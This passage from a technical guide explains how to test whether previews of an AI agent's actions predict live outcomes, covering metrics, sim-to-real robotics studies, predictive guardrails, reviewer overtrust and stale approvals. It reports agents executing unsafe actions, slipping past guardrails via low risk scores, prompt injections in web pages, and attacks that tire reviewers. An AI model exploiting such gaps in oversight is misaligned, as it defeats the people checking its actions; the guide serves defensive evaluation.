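The engineer first decides what counts as harm, such as the loss of any file that the task didn't require deleting. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust the standard after seeing the results. Each action then goes through four steps:

1. Run the preview and store the starting state, the exact commands, the predicted changes and the verdict (safe or harmful).
2. Run the same action from the same starting state, either on the live system or in a trusted copy.
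3. List what the real run changed and compare this list with the preview's.
4. Find the source of each difference.

Harmful actions have to run in a copy of the live system, so the test can't measure any gap between the two. Running some harmless actions in both gives an idea of how large that gap is.

Actions that the preview flagged as harmful need a real run too. If the engineer runs only the actions that passed, there is no way to tell how many of the flagged ones were false alarms.

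| Possible source of a difference | How to check |
|---|---|
| The preview started from a different or outdated state | Repeat the preview from the state recorded just before the real run |
| The agent acted differently | Compare the two lists of commands |
| The preview's record left something out | Look for the missing change in the sandbox itself and in the network logs |
| The result varies from run to run | Run the action several times in identical copies |
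| The simulated system responds differently | See whether the difference remains after the other checks |

A simulated tool may return an error only because the simulator lacks a user who exists in the real application, so it makes sense to check the starting state first. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use personal applications, infers each call's starting state from the real record and loads it into the simulator. Any remaining difference between the simulated and real results comes from the simulated tool's logic.

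Variation between runs is easy to mistake for a bad preview. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that a robot can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next from the same starting position. They therefore used the same random seed in both runs and averaged the simulated result over 20 slightly different positions. A language-model agent can also choose different commands each time. The engineer should replay stored commands to test the preview alone, and have the agent work out the task afresh to test the whole procedure.

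Each run also has to be judged for success or harm, and an automatic judge can be wrong. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) describes a separate test of the judge, in which it and human raters score the same videos. If their scores disagree, the fault is in the judging, regardless of how good the simulator is.

### Measures and a worked example

The strictest measure is exact state match:

exact state match = previews that predict the whole final state correctly ÷ all previews

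The engineer should calculate it separately for actions that change something, which are much harder to predict. Because the measure doesn't distinguish trivial mistakes from dangerous ones, a safety check needs three more:

share of hazards caught = harmful actions flagged ÷ all harmful actions

false-alarm rate = harmless actions flagged ÷ all harmless actions

harmful share of passed actions = harmful actions passed ÷ all actions passed

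Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The preview flags 80% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Twenty harmful actions get through, which is 0.21% of the 9,425 that pass. Without the preview, the share would be 1%. The reviewer must also review 495 false alarms, and only about one in seven flagged actions is harmful.

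A second preview has the same false-alarm rate but catches only 30% of the harmful actions. It lets the other 70 through, and they make up 0.74% of the actions it passes. This preview is much worse than the first, but its overall accuracy is almost the same. The first correctly classifies 80 harmful and 9,405 harmless actions, an accuracy of 94.9%, and the second correctly classifies 30 and 9,405, or 94.4%. A preview that passes everything would have an accuracy of 99%, higher than both, because 99% of the actions are harmless.

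The harmful share of passed actions also depends on the agent. If 1,000 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, the first preview would let 200 through, and 2.3% of the passed actions would be harmful. A result from a careful agent therefore doesn't apply to a careless one, even with the same preview.

None of these figures accounts for severity. Twenty missed hazards could all be misnamed files, or one could be a deleted customer database, so the engineer should count the worst kinds of harm separately.

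### Why one-step accuracy isn't enough

For a task with several steps, the simplest estimate is

chance that every step is right = accuracy per step ^ number of steps

This gives the 36% mentioned earlier for 20 steps at 95% accuracy per step. To get all 20 steps right 90% of the time, a preview would need about 99.5% accuracy per step.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and every step is equally hard, which is rarely true. If a preview of a 20-step run always gets only the twentieth step wrong, its average accuracy is 95%, but it never predicts a whole run correctly. If it instead gets every step wrong in one run out of twenty and none wrong in the rest, its average accuracy is still 95%, but it predicts 95% of whole runs correctly. A preview with 95% accuracy per step can therefore predict anywhere from 0% to 95% of whole runs correctly.

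One-step tests also usually start each step from the real state, whereas in a rollout one mistake can cause several more. But some mistakes don't affect the outcome. The only way to find out how these effects combine is to test whole runs.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well previews predict live outcomes in text-based environments. They trained small language models to simulate the environments, using tens of thousands of sessions per environment, mostly recorded with GPT-4o as the agent. Seven agents then attempted tasks inside the simulation, and the researchers replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The real environment is the program that the model imitates, so the real WebShop is itself a mock shopping site.

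The table shows the results with one of the two trained world models, averaged over the seven agents.

| Environment | Replies predicted exactly | Success when acting directly | Success in simulation | Success when replayed for real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 62% | 58% | 59% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45% | 42% | 41% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99% | 100% | 92% |
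| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30% | 22% | 20% |

Li and colleagues divide the last column by the success rate when acting directly to get what they call the consistency ratio. It was 0.96 for ALFWorld, 0.91 for SciWorld, 0.92 for TextWorld and 0.67 for WebShop. If mistakes were independent, 79% accuracy would produce ten correct replies in a row only about one time in ten. The plans made in the simulated shop succeeded far more often than that, presumably because many wrong details on a page don't affect the purchase. Exact matching also understates accuracy on TextWorld, where different wordings can describe the same state.

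For a safety check, the more important figure is how many plans succeed in the preview and then fail. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, every TextWorld plan succeeded in the simulation, but only 69% succeeded when replayed, so nearly a third of the passed previews were wrong. Some plans also failed in the preview but worked when replayed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 46% of the simulated SciWorld tasks, but 58% of the same plans succeeded when replayed. The consistency ratio does not show either kind of mistake because it compares averages.

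Plans by weaker agents transferred less reliably. Li and colleagues explain that these agents took actions unlike those in the GPT-4o sessions used to train the world model. In SciWorld, they trained a model on the same number of sessions from four different agents, and the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which wasn't one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81. Anyone who switches agents should therefore repeat the paired test.

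Starting with real observations produced the biggest improvement. In WebShop, the world model had to invent the search results, and a plan to buy an invented product is useless in the actual shop. When the rollout started from real search results, the consistency ratio for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. A search changes nothing in the shop, so an agent can safely run one before the preview begins.

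Li and colleagues also used the world model to check purchases, which are final in WebShop. The agent simulated the checkout first and completed it only if the world model predicted success. GPT-4-turbo's task success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks, but was 26% with up to 50. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 61% to 65% with up to four checks, but was 62% with up to 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's behaviour and lead it into situations that the world model predicts less well. The success rates don't show how many bad purchases the check let through.

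### How many trials a test needs

A preview that catches every harmful action in a test may still miss some later. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of 300 harmful actions is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when m is about 1%, so catching all 300 shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 1%. When a test has no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of harmful actions tested, so lowering it to 0.1% would require catching about 3,000 harmful actions without a miss.

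Harmless trials don't count towards these totals. If one action in a hundred is harmful, the engineer has to run about 30,000 ordinary actions to collect 300 harmful ones, or three million if the rate is one in ten thousand. The practical solution is to plant hazards in a copy of the system, for example by altering working commands to change a folder path, widen a search or remove a condition.

The engineer still has to execute each altered command to find out whether it does harm. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this method to test world models for robots. They added faults such as a weak grip or an early release to recordings of successful movements, then executed the altered movements in a simulator. Of 1,680 altered movements in the main test, 1,196 still succeeded. In a separate experiment, they trained a model with all such movements labelled as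 failures, and the model learned to give low scores to successful ones too.

In the test, a world model trained on the standard data was strongly biased towards predicting success. It predicted success for 80% of the 484 movements that failed in reality, and failure for 31% of those that succeeded. The average scores for the two groups were almost identical, so the model could hardly tell them apart.

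After further training that included planted failures, the model missed 30% of the failures, though its false-alarm rate rose to 38%. On another set of tasks, it missed only 2.5% of the failures both before and after this training, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successful movements. A failed task isn't necessarily harmful, but a safety check can also miss very few harmful actions just by flagging nearly every action, so a test has to report both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate.

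Planted hazards have their own limits. They measure only how well the preview catches the kinds of mistake that the tester thought of, and 300 versions of the same wrong path are much weaker evidence than 300 different mistakes. They are also far more common in the test than in ordinary use. To estimate the harmful share of passed actions, the engineer should combine the share of hazards caught, c, from the planted test with the false-alarm rate, f, and the share of harmful actions, p, from ordinary use:

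harmful share of passed actions = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p = 1%, c = 80% and f = 5%, this gives the 0.21% from the example.

### What robotics shows about simulated tests

Robotics researchers often want to know which of several control programs, called policies, works best. A simulation can answer this even if its success rates are wrong, as long as it puts the policies in the right order. Rank correlation measures the agreement between the two orders. If d is the difference between a policy's simulated and real rank, and n is the number of policies, then without ties

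rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

A value of 1 means the orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If a simulation ranks five policies correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the result is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. Many researchers instead report Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the success rates themselves follow a straight line.

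In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, an early comparison of this kind, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room in 3D and ran nine navigation policies along the same routes in the scan and in the room, with 405 runs in each. With the simulator settings of a 2019 competition, the Pearson correlation between success in simulation and in the room was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their success rates in the room varied widely.

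One reason was that the simulator let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, and the policies had learned to exploit this. The real robot stopped on contact. With sliding switched off, the correlation rose to 0.844. Kadian and colleagues chose this setting because it gave the best correlation for these nine policies in this room, so the correlation may be lower for other policies or rooms.

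The simulated task also has to match the real one. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between scores on a general benchmark and real results, so systems that scored higher tended to do worse in reality. With a simulation of the actual tasks, the correlation was 0.895.

Newer tests use world models that generate video of what the robot's cameras would see. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that such a model preserved the ranking of policies, although it had trouble showing realistic contact with objects. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared predictions for eight policies and five tasks with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the policies accurately but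 predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. When one policy was tested with new backgrounds, distracting objects and unfamiliar items, the Pearson correlation between predicted and real results across these conditions was 0.86.

The researchers also used the model to look for hazards. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The real robot did the same when they recreated the scenes with props. These tests show that the model can find real hazards, but they don't measure how many it misses.

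Two 2026 papers found near-perfect correlations between previewed and live results. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 for eight policies. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six policies in the same 90 sessions and got 0.983 and 0.956. Their predicted success rates were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. With so few policies, though, adding one could change the correlations. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

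Predictions can also be accurate on average but wrong in individual cases. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) describes a test of seven policies in 15 sessions each. The new world model's predicted success rates were off by an average of 4.8 percentage points, but it correctly predicted only a third of the real successes. The published percentages imply that 9 of the 105 trials succeeded. The model predicted success in 10, and 7 of those had actually failed. A comparison model predicted three successes, all of them wrong, and still had a slightly higher overall accuracy (89% against 88%). A researcher choosing between policies might accept these errors, but someone approving a single action needs the prediction for that action to be right.

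Many of the wrong predictions are too favourable. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model, trained mostly on successful attempts, predicted a successful one. According to *GroundedDream* (2026), two world models overestimated success most for the weaker policies, which made those policies look closer to the good ones than they were. The same bias in an agent's preview would hide the most hazards when the agent is least reliable.

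A preview can also predict the right outcome but get the steps wrong. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but the way it did so differed between the two. *WorldFailBench* (2026) reports that even the world model that best tracked success rates did not reliably show how policies fail. A reviewer who wants to prevent a failure needs to know where it happens, so a paired test should compare the steps as well as the outcome.

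Badithela and colleagues developed a way to use an imperfect simulator without trusting it completely. They run many simulated trials and a smaller number of real ones, each paired with a simulated twin, and then correct the simulated average:

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If the simulated average is 70% but the simulator scores 8 points too high in the paired trials, the estimate is 62%. For a policy whose paired results had a correlation of 0.72, the method needed 60 real trials to match the precision of about 80 without the simulator, or roughly 25% fewer.

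For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 across four starting positions for the objects. When the researchers left out the fourth position, which was hard both in simulation and in reality, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulated trials no longer helped. The simulation predicted that the robot would do worse in the hard position, but not which objects it would fail to handle in the easy ones. An engineer who tests an agent's preview on a mixture of obviously safe and obviously dangerous actions could similarly overestimate how well it predicts live outcomes, so the test should include plenty of actions that look alike but have different effects.

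## Deciding from a preview whether to go ahead

Even a preview that correctly predicts every effect of an action may not be enough to decide whether to take it. That decision often depends on who asked for the action and what the rules allow, and the preview may not show either.

### Execute, ask or block

Suppose an agent is about to install a software update from an unverified third-party website. A world model correctly predicts that the update will install successfully but leaves out that the source is unverified, so the agent goes ahead. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show how an accurate prediction can support the wrong decision. The paper distinguishes three possible decisions, each of which needs different information.

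| Decision | When it is right | What the decision-maker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The rules permit the action as it stands | What the action will do, and that the rules allow it |
| Ask | Someone first has to settle the authority for the action, its scope or the user's intention | What is unclear, and who can settle it |
| Block | The rules prohibit the action even if the user confirms it | The rule, and the fact that breaks it |

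A company might permit updates from the software's own maker, require an administrator's consent on shared servers, and prohibit updates from unverified sources. The installation could look the same in all three cases. To decide, the agent needs to know the update's source and the type of machine. Neither fact is an effect of the installation, so even a complete list of predicted changes could omit both.

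A system that never asks the user for approval can look safe. If it blocks every doubtful payment, it sends no money by mistake, but the user can't approve a payment they wanted. If it executes doubtful payments instead, the user doesn't get to decide whether to make them.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control to a person, who may change the details of an action before it runs. The changed action then needs a new preview, because the old one no longer describes it.

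### Plausible predictions with missing evidence

Hu and colleagues built SafeWebWorld, a set of cases about actions on websites, to test whether predictions support the right decision. In each case, a model receives the user's goal, the rules, the current page and a proposed action. It must predict the result, state the evidence that matters for safety, and choose whether to execute, ask or block. The action is unsafe in four-fifths of the 3,000 test cases, meaning that the right decision is to ask or block. The dangers include hostile instructions hidden in a page, unauthorised payments, malicious downloads, phishing and leaks of private data.

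Ten openly available models each made predictions for the same 300 cases, and a human reviewer with AI assistance judged 86.1% of the 3,000 predictions plausible. Plausibility was almost unrelated to whether the action should go ahead. The published counts imply that 86.5% of predictions for unsafe actions were plausible, compared with 84.5% for safe ones.

On the 240 unsafe cases, the models recovered only 23% to 38% of the decisive evidence. The scoring probably understates their performance, because a program counted how many words of the reference answer appeared in the model's answer. A model that wrote "unknown publisher" where the reference had "unverified source" would get no credit.

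The decisions don't depend on matching words, and they were often wrong too. In the full test, a web world model called WebSynthesis executed only two of the 2,400 unsafe actions, but it didn't choose "ask" in any of the 409 cases that required it.

Hu and colleagues also ran three commercial models on the 300 cases. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Unsafe actions executed | Correct decisions to ask | Correct decisions to block | Decisive evidence recovered |
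|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 27 of 240 | 6 of 41 | 174 of 199 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 of 240 | 2 of 41 | 165 of 199 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 of 240 | 6 of 41 | 190 of 199 | 31% |

All three executed at least 95% of the safe actions, so they weren't simply refusing everything. Their main weakness was asking.

Hu and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the three services ran with different settings. The test also doesn't estimate how often agents fail in real use. More than half of the test cases are artificial, and patterns in their wording can partly reveal the right answer. The plausibility figure is limited too, because the reviewer compared each prediction with an expected result that the researchers had written, and nobody ran the actions to see what would happen.

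Another experiment tested whether a prediction can replace the original facts. Given the goal, rules, page and action, the model Llama-3.1-8B executed none of the unsafe actions and asked in 76% of the cases where it should have. Given only the predicted result, it executed 16% of the unsafe actions. Given both, it executed 0.8% and asked in only 26% of the cases where it should have. Adding the prediction made its decisions worse even though it still had all the original facts. Qwen3-8B also did worse with the prediction alone, but adding the prediction to the original facts made little difference. A reviewer's screen should therefore show the request, the applicable rule and the source of any file next to the preview.

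Training a model to state the evidence doesn't guarantee better decisions, because the model can state a danger and still choose the wrong response to it. After such training, the Llama model recovered 88% of the evidence, up from 23%, but its share of correct decisions to ask fell from 74% to less than 1%. Most of that fall happened in an earlier stage of training.

The researchers recovered much of the lost ability by adjusting how the models' internal scores became decisions. Their best system, which combined two models, averaged 96% accuracy across the three decisions. But on 30 sets of closely matched cases, each with one action to execute, one to ask about and one to block, it got all three right in only 9% of the sets. Tests of such a system should include cases that differ only in who gave permission or how far it extends.

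### How a predictive guardrail works

A predictive guardrail is a program that uses predictions to decide whether an agent's action may run. It typically works in a loop:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A world model predicts the immediate result and possible later consequences.
3. The guardrail compares the prediction with a list of rules and gives the action a risk score.
4. If the score is low enough, the action runs.
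5. If not, the guardrail blocks the action and tells the agent what is wrong. The agent proposes a revised action, which goes through the same check.

Film crews revise plans in a similar way when a head of department sends techvis back. An agent could keep proposing bad alternatives indefinitely, so the designer limits the number of attempts. When the agent reaches the limit, the safest response is usually to stop and ask the user.

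In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) designed such a guardrail mainly to catch delayed harm. In one of their examples, an agent upgrades the computer's main copy of the programming language Python to get a software project running. The project now works, but the operating system's own tools relied on the old version and break later. A check of the immediate result would show only a successful upgrade.

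In its own tests, SafePred helped an agent based on GPT-4o follow safety rules more often and complete more tasks. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, the agent followed the rules in 99% of tasks, up from 87%, and completed 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, where attackers have planted instructions in web pages, rule-following rose from 55% to 98% and completion from 63% to 98%. With HarmonyGuard, a guardrail that checks actions without predicting their consequences, the agent followed the rules in 93% of tasks on both sets but completed fewer tasks than with SafePred.

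The feedback seems to explain much of the improvement in completion. In one case, a command needed an administrator's password, and the world model predicted that the agent would type the placeholder "password". After the guardrail's feedback, the agent instead stopped at the prompt and waited for the user to enter the real password.

On OS-Harm, the guarded agent processed nearly twice as much text as the unguarded one and took about three times as long. In a test on recorded WASP sessions, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions.

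These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. Chen and colleagues took SafePred's rules from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so SafePred had a good description of what the tests would penalise. A company's own rules may be vaguer, and the researchers found that unclear rules lead to poor risk assessments. The evidence on delayed harm is also thin. Of the 44 tasks they selected for long-term risk, the unguarded agent followed the rules in 41, so SafePred could improve on only three.

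### A broader test of blocking

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on four newer models. The agents did digital work, such as publishing reports and filing complaints, as well as household tasks in simulation. Each agent worked first without predictions, then with a world model it could consult, and then with a guardrail that could block its actions.

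The table compares the agents' results without predictions to their results with blocking. The safety and completion scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit. "Safe success" is the share of household tasks that the agent completed while passing the safety checks.

| Model | Digital work: safety score | Digital work: completion score | Household tasks: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23% → 22% |
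| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20% → 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28% → 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 28% → 26% |

Blocking made all four agents safer at digital work, though two of them completed noticeably less. On household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited. The guarded agents also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) on digital work and 3.2 times as many on household tasks. With per-token billing, a $1 digital task would cost about $6.

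Just offering agents the predictions helped less. They consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the change rarely turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Safety scores rose for two agents and fell for the other two.

A guardrail can detect a hazard and still let the action through. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulated strip couldn't be switched off. The agent then proposed pouring again. The world model's output still mentioned the live strip, but this time it gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured the water and failed the safety check. A better guardrail would have kept track of the remaining hazard and prompted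 the user to move the mug.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how far ahead world models can detect risk. Seven models read part of a recorded session and predicted whether the next action, or one several steps later, would break a rule. Several caught a much smaller share of the risky actions when predicting beyond the next action, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. The decline was uneven, and some models recovered at later steps. Still, a forecast made at the start of a task doesn't adequately replace a new check before each important action.

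### Why an accurate preview isn't enough

Zhao and colleagues altered the predictions to test whether the agents were using them. In one condition, they kept the guardrail's verdict on each action but replaced its explanation with unrelated text. With Qwen3.5-27B, the safety score on digital work rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The explanation evidently mattered more for finishing the task than for safety. The guardrail could still block actions without it, but the agent had less information about what to do instead.

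In another condition, the researchers reversed the guardrail's verdicts, so it tended to pass risky actions and block safe ones. The safety score reached 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a comparison of guardrails needs both scores.

The researchers then replaced the predictions with real results by running each proposed action in a sandbox copy first. This raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 without reducing completion, but Qwen and GLM scored slightly lower on safety than they had with ordinary predictions. All three agents still broke some rules, even though each sandbox run had tested the exact action proposed. A harmless first step can lead to a harmful later one, and an agent may not apply what it learned from one check to the rest of the task.

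In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) came even closer to removing the fidelity gap by giving agents an exact clone of the environment to try actions in before taking them for real. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes into place in the puzzle game Sokoban.

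With the clone available, the average success rate fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Some models rarely used the clone. GPT-5, for example, simulated at least one action in only 21% of tasks. Llama 4 Maverick did so in nearly all tasks, but its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Results got even worse when the researchers required agents to simulate before acting.

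Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress, while others misread the results. Success was lower when agents ran more simulations, although difficult tasks may have caused both. Qian and colleagues also noticed that agents often used a simulation to confirm their first idea. They suggest having agents simulate several possibilities and compare them.

Zhao and colleagues saw agents seek confirmation in safety checks too. One agent prepared a compliance report and consulted the world model before filing it. The world model gave a risk score of zero, and the agent took this as support and filed the report. The evaluation then recorded a violation of an access rule.

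The models in Qian and colleagues' study are now old, and the study measured success at tasks, not harm, so the size of the effect may not apply to current agents. But together with the sandbox results, it is good evidence that low fidelity isn't the only obstacle. An agent also has to run previews at the right times, interpret the results correctly and change its plan accordingly. Engineers can leave some of this to a separate program, for example one that runs the preview before every deletion and blocks any deletion outside the permitted folder, however the agent interprets the result.

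### Reviewers who trust a passed preview

People can also be poor judges of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and approved or rejected its commands. The researchers replaced the text of one command with something clearly dangerous, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

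Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making that classifier the default. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, and they saw only the text of the command, not a preview of its effects. In normal use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. People may think harder about a whole plan, but they can also reject one for reasons unrelated to safety.

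The figures also show how much a human reviewer adds to an automatic check. The testers rejected 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%). They hadn't seen the classifier's verdicts, so trust in those verdicts can't explain the difference. Some dangerous commands were apparently hard for both to recognise. A reviewer may therefore catch a smaller share of the hazards that a preview has missed than of hazards in general, even without misplaced trust in the preview.

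Trust can lower the share further, and the closest evidence comes from breast-cancer screening. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) asked 152 people without medical expertise to look for cancers in mammograms shown beside messages from a simulated automatic check. Each person saw 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer, and the check missed 10 of those. Participants relied on the check too much, which made them more likely to miss a cancer when it was wrong.

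In two of the four experiments, every image had a message, such as "Cancer Absent". In the other two, a message appeared only when the check flagged a possible cancer. Participants missed fewer cancers when the messages appeared only as warnings and used definite wording. This suggests that an agent's preview should leave out the green "safe" label and show a clear warning when it finds a problem.

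Experts may also make worse decisions with computer aids. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study of 271 radiologists, which found that the aids of the time had no benefit and that radiologists detected a smaller share of cancers when using them.

There is less evidence about people who supervise agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight research it draws on predates agents that work for long periods, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the findings apply to them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found far more defects in some than in others. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed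 small but important errors when they read a detailed list of an agent's steps.

### When a preview makes review worse

A preview can do more harm than good if reviewers relax too much when it passes an action. In the earlier example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose reviewers without a preview catch 60% of the harmful actions, so 40 get through. With a preview, they stop every harmful action it flags but catch only 20% of the harmful actions it passes. These percentages are assumptions.

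| Share of harmful actions the preview catches | Harmful actions it passes | Caught by reviewers | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preview | – | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 70 | 14 | 56 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 80% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The preview helps only if it catches more than half of the harmful actions. If it catches 30%, 56 out of 100 harmful actions get through, compared with 40 when reviewers work without a preview. This happens because reviewers are less careful with actions that the preview has passed. If they still caught 60% of the harmful actions it missed, only 28 would get through.

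In general, if reviewers catch a share r of harmful actions without a preview, and a share p of those that the preview has passed, the break-even point is

share the preview must catch = (r − p) ÷ (1 − p)

With r = 60% and p = 20%, this gives 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 50%. The break-even rate is higher for careful reviewers. If they would catch 90% unaided but only 20% after a pass, the preview has to catch 87.5%. With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%, a preview would need to catch only about 9%, even if trusting it reduced their own catch rate to 5%.

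The calculation assumes that reviewers stop every harmful action the preview flags. But after 495 false alarms from the 80% preview, they may start to dismiss real warnings. If they approved one in ten of the 80 correctly flagged actions, another 8 would get through, for a total of 24.

An engineer can measure r and p by mixing ordinary requests with harmful ones that the preview wrongly passes, with real execution disabled, as in Anthropic's experiment. Half the reviewers see each request with the preview's verdict, and the other half see it without. Because both groups judge the same requests, the difference between their results shows the effect of trust in the preview, separately from how hard the harmful requests are to spot. To estimate r for all harmful actions, the reviewers who don't see the verdict also need to judge some that the preview catches.

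According to research summarised in *Waypoint* (2026), explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it is right, while showing sources can help them judge when to trust it. On the review screen for the software update, a fluent paragraph about why the installation is safe could therefore be worse than a line with the download address and a warning that nobody has verified it.

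The agent shouldn't write the line that summarizes its action for the reviewer. A separate program should take the address from the actual command and the list of changes from the preview's record. Otherwise, hostile text on a web page could cause the agent to leave them out. The Singapore Consensus describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

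## Carrying out the approved plan on the live system

After a reviewer approves a preview, a program can replay the previewed commands on the live system, in the same order and with the same values, or the agent can do the task again from scratch. The film *Gravity* combined the two methods by having robots replay a stored camera path while the actors gave new performances in front of them.

Only replaying the commands from the preview ensures that the reviewer has seen what runs on the live system. A language model can choose different commands for the same request, especially if a page or error message is different the second time. For example, an agent might free disk space in the preview by compressing old log files, then find compression too slow on the live server and delete the files instead. This would still achieve the goal the reviewer approved, but with a deletion that wasn't in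 the preview.

A replay can also go wrong because its commands stay the same even when the live system responds differently. A stored click on the third button of a web page may land on "Delete" if the site has since added a button. The program should store the expected reply to each command and stop when the real reply differs in any way that matters. If the agent then finds a workaround, that is a new action and needs a new preview.

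Some tasks vary too much for a replay. For these, the harness can let the agent choose its actions again, but run only the commands that match an approved list and send the rest to the reviewer.

### When the preview is out of date

Even an exact replay can do damage if the state has changed since the preview. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), the first study of it in language-model agents, Lilienthal and Hong wrote 66 realistic tasks and tried three remedies: rewording the request, monitoring the state for changes, and merging the check and the action into one tool. Using all three together reduced the share of runs containing the flaw from 12% to 8%. Browser agents are especially exposed because a page can change between an agent's plan and its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026)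 cites a study that found the flaw common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents.

The simplest precaution is to let approvals expire, for example after an hour. This reduces the risk that the state changes between the preview and the live run, but it can still change within the hour. Locking the data prevents this, but nobody else can edit the data while the reviewer decides, so a lock suits a review that takes seconds better than one that takes an afternoon. A third option is to record the state during the preview, compare it with the current state just before the live run, and refuse the plan if they differ. This lets other people keep working, but someone may have to preview and approve the plan again.

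A small gap remains if the check and the action are separate steps. Cryptocurrency wallets have this problem when they simulate a transaction to show the user which tokens would leave the account and which would arrive. The simulation uses the network's state at that moment, but other people's transactions may go through before the user signs and the network executes the transaction. If the price has moved by then, the user may receive less than the preview showed.

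Signing quickly shortens the gap but can't remove it. It is safer to write limits into the transaction itself, such as the smallest acceptable amount and a deadline. The network checks these limits as it executes the transaction and cancels the exchange if it would break one, although the user usually still pays a fee.

### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform can also replay a previewed plan and refuse one that is out of date. The procedure has six steps:

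1. The engineer runs `terraform plan -out=tfplan`, which works out the changes and saves them in a file.
2. Terraform adds two values to the file. The "lineage" identifies the series of state records that the plan belongs to, and the "serial" is a number that rises with each new record.
3. A reviewer reads the plan and approves it.
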